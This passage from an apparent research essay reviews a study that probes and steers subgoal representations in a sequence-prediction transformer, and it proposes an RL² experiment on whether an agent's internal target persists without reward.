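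In the grid, linear probes could still read the current subgoal from a six-layer transformer's activations. The probes became more confident as the observed agent made more moves. They improved with depth up to about the fourth layer and stayed accurate after that. The network had inferred a subgoal lasting many steps, although its task was only to predict the next action and observation.

Kobayashi and colleagues then tried to control the network. For each subgoal they trained a small matrix U and changed the activations, e, at one layer by

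e ← e + Ue

while the network's own weights stayed frozen. Switching on these controllers in the right order made the network carry out longer tasks than it had trained on, with subgoals in new orders, and it succeeded at a high rate. The controllers worked best near the middle of the network, even though the subgoal remained easy to decode right up to the last layer. Kobayashi and colleagues' explanation is that the layers after the middle turn a subgoal into individual moves. A probe's accuracy is thus a poor guide to where an intervention will work.

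The controllers learned from labelled examples, so they might have added some skill that the network lacked, but further experiments make this less likely to be the full explanation. The researchers trained a second network, the metacontroller, to generate controllers without any subgoal labels, and it learned to switch between them almost exactly when the observed agent changed its subgoal. When they trained the metacontroller and the original network together from the beginning, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the start. The division into subgoals therefore seems to depend on what the original network had already learned from prediction.

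It was also useful for learning. In the new tasks, the agent was rewarded only after completing the whole sequence of subgoals, and random actions from the pretrained network succeeded about once in a million attempts. Standard reinforcement learning failed to improve on this within a million episodes. Reinforcement learning reached a high success rate when it chose among the metacontroller's codes and left the individual moves to the network.

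The study's original network never received a reward, so the subgoals in its activations can't be copies of a reward signal. This gives the study a clear advantage over experiments with RL² agents as evidence for a distinct objective. Steering the subgoals also changed where the network went without impairing its ability to move, which is the kind of result the third claim requires.

But the subgoals originally belonged to the agents that the network was predicting. The probe found a representation of where another agent is going, and the controllers made the network act on it. The result also doesn't show that the network scores alternatives by how well they serve the subgoal. The network might have a separate routine for each colour, such as "head for blue and go round any obstacle", and the controller might only select among them. Random walls rule out a memorised list of moves, but they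 don't rule out a reactive rule like this.

The experiments on sequence prediction support the claim about internal steps, and those on subgoals support part of the claim about a distinct objective. They used different networks, so their results can't simply be combined.

A test on one RL² agent could combine them. Suppose the agent has trained on mazes in which a different colour is rewarded in each trial, and probes have found where it represents the current target. While red is rewarded, a researcher changes the represented target to blue for a few steps and then lets the agent continue. If the agent walks to blue, receives nothing and turns back to red, the reward signal still controls the target. If it keeps returning to blue for many more unrewarded visits than it normally needs to notice that a colour is no longer rewarded, the target is partly independent of the signal. The researcher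 could then open a shorter route to blue during the pause before a move and check whether the decoded plan switches to it, which would test whether the agent uses the target to compare routes. Without evidence of that comparison, the persistent target could just be a memory that fades slowly.
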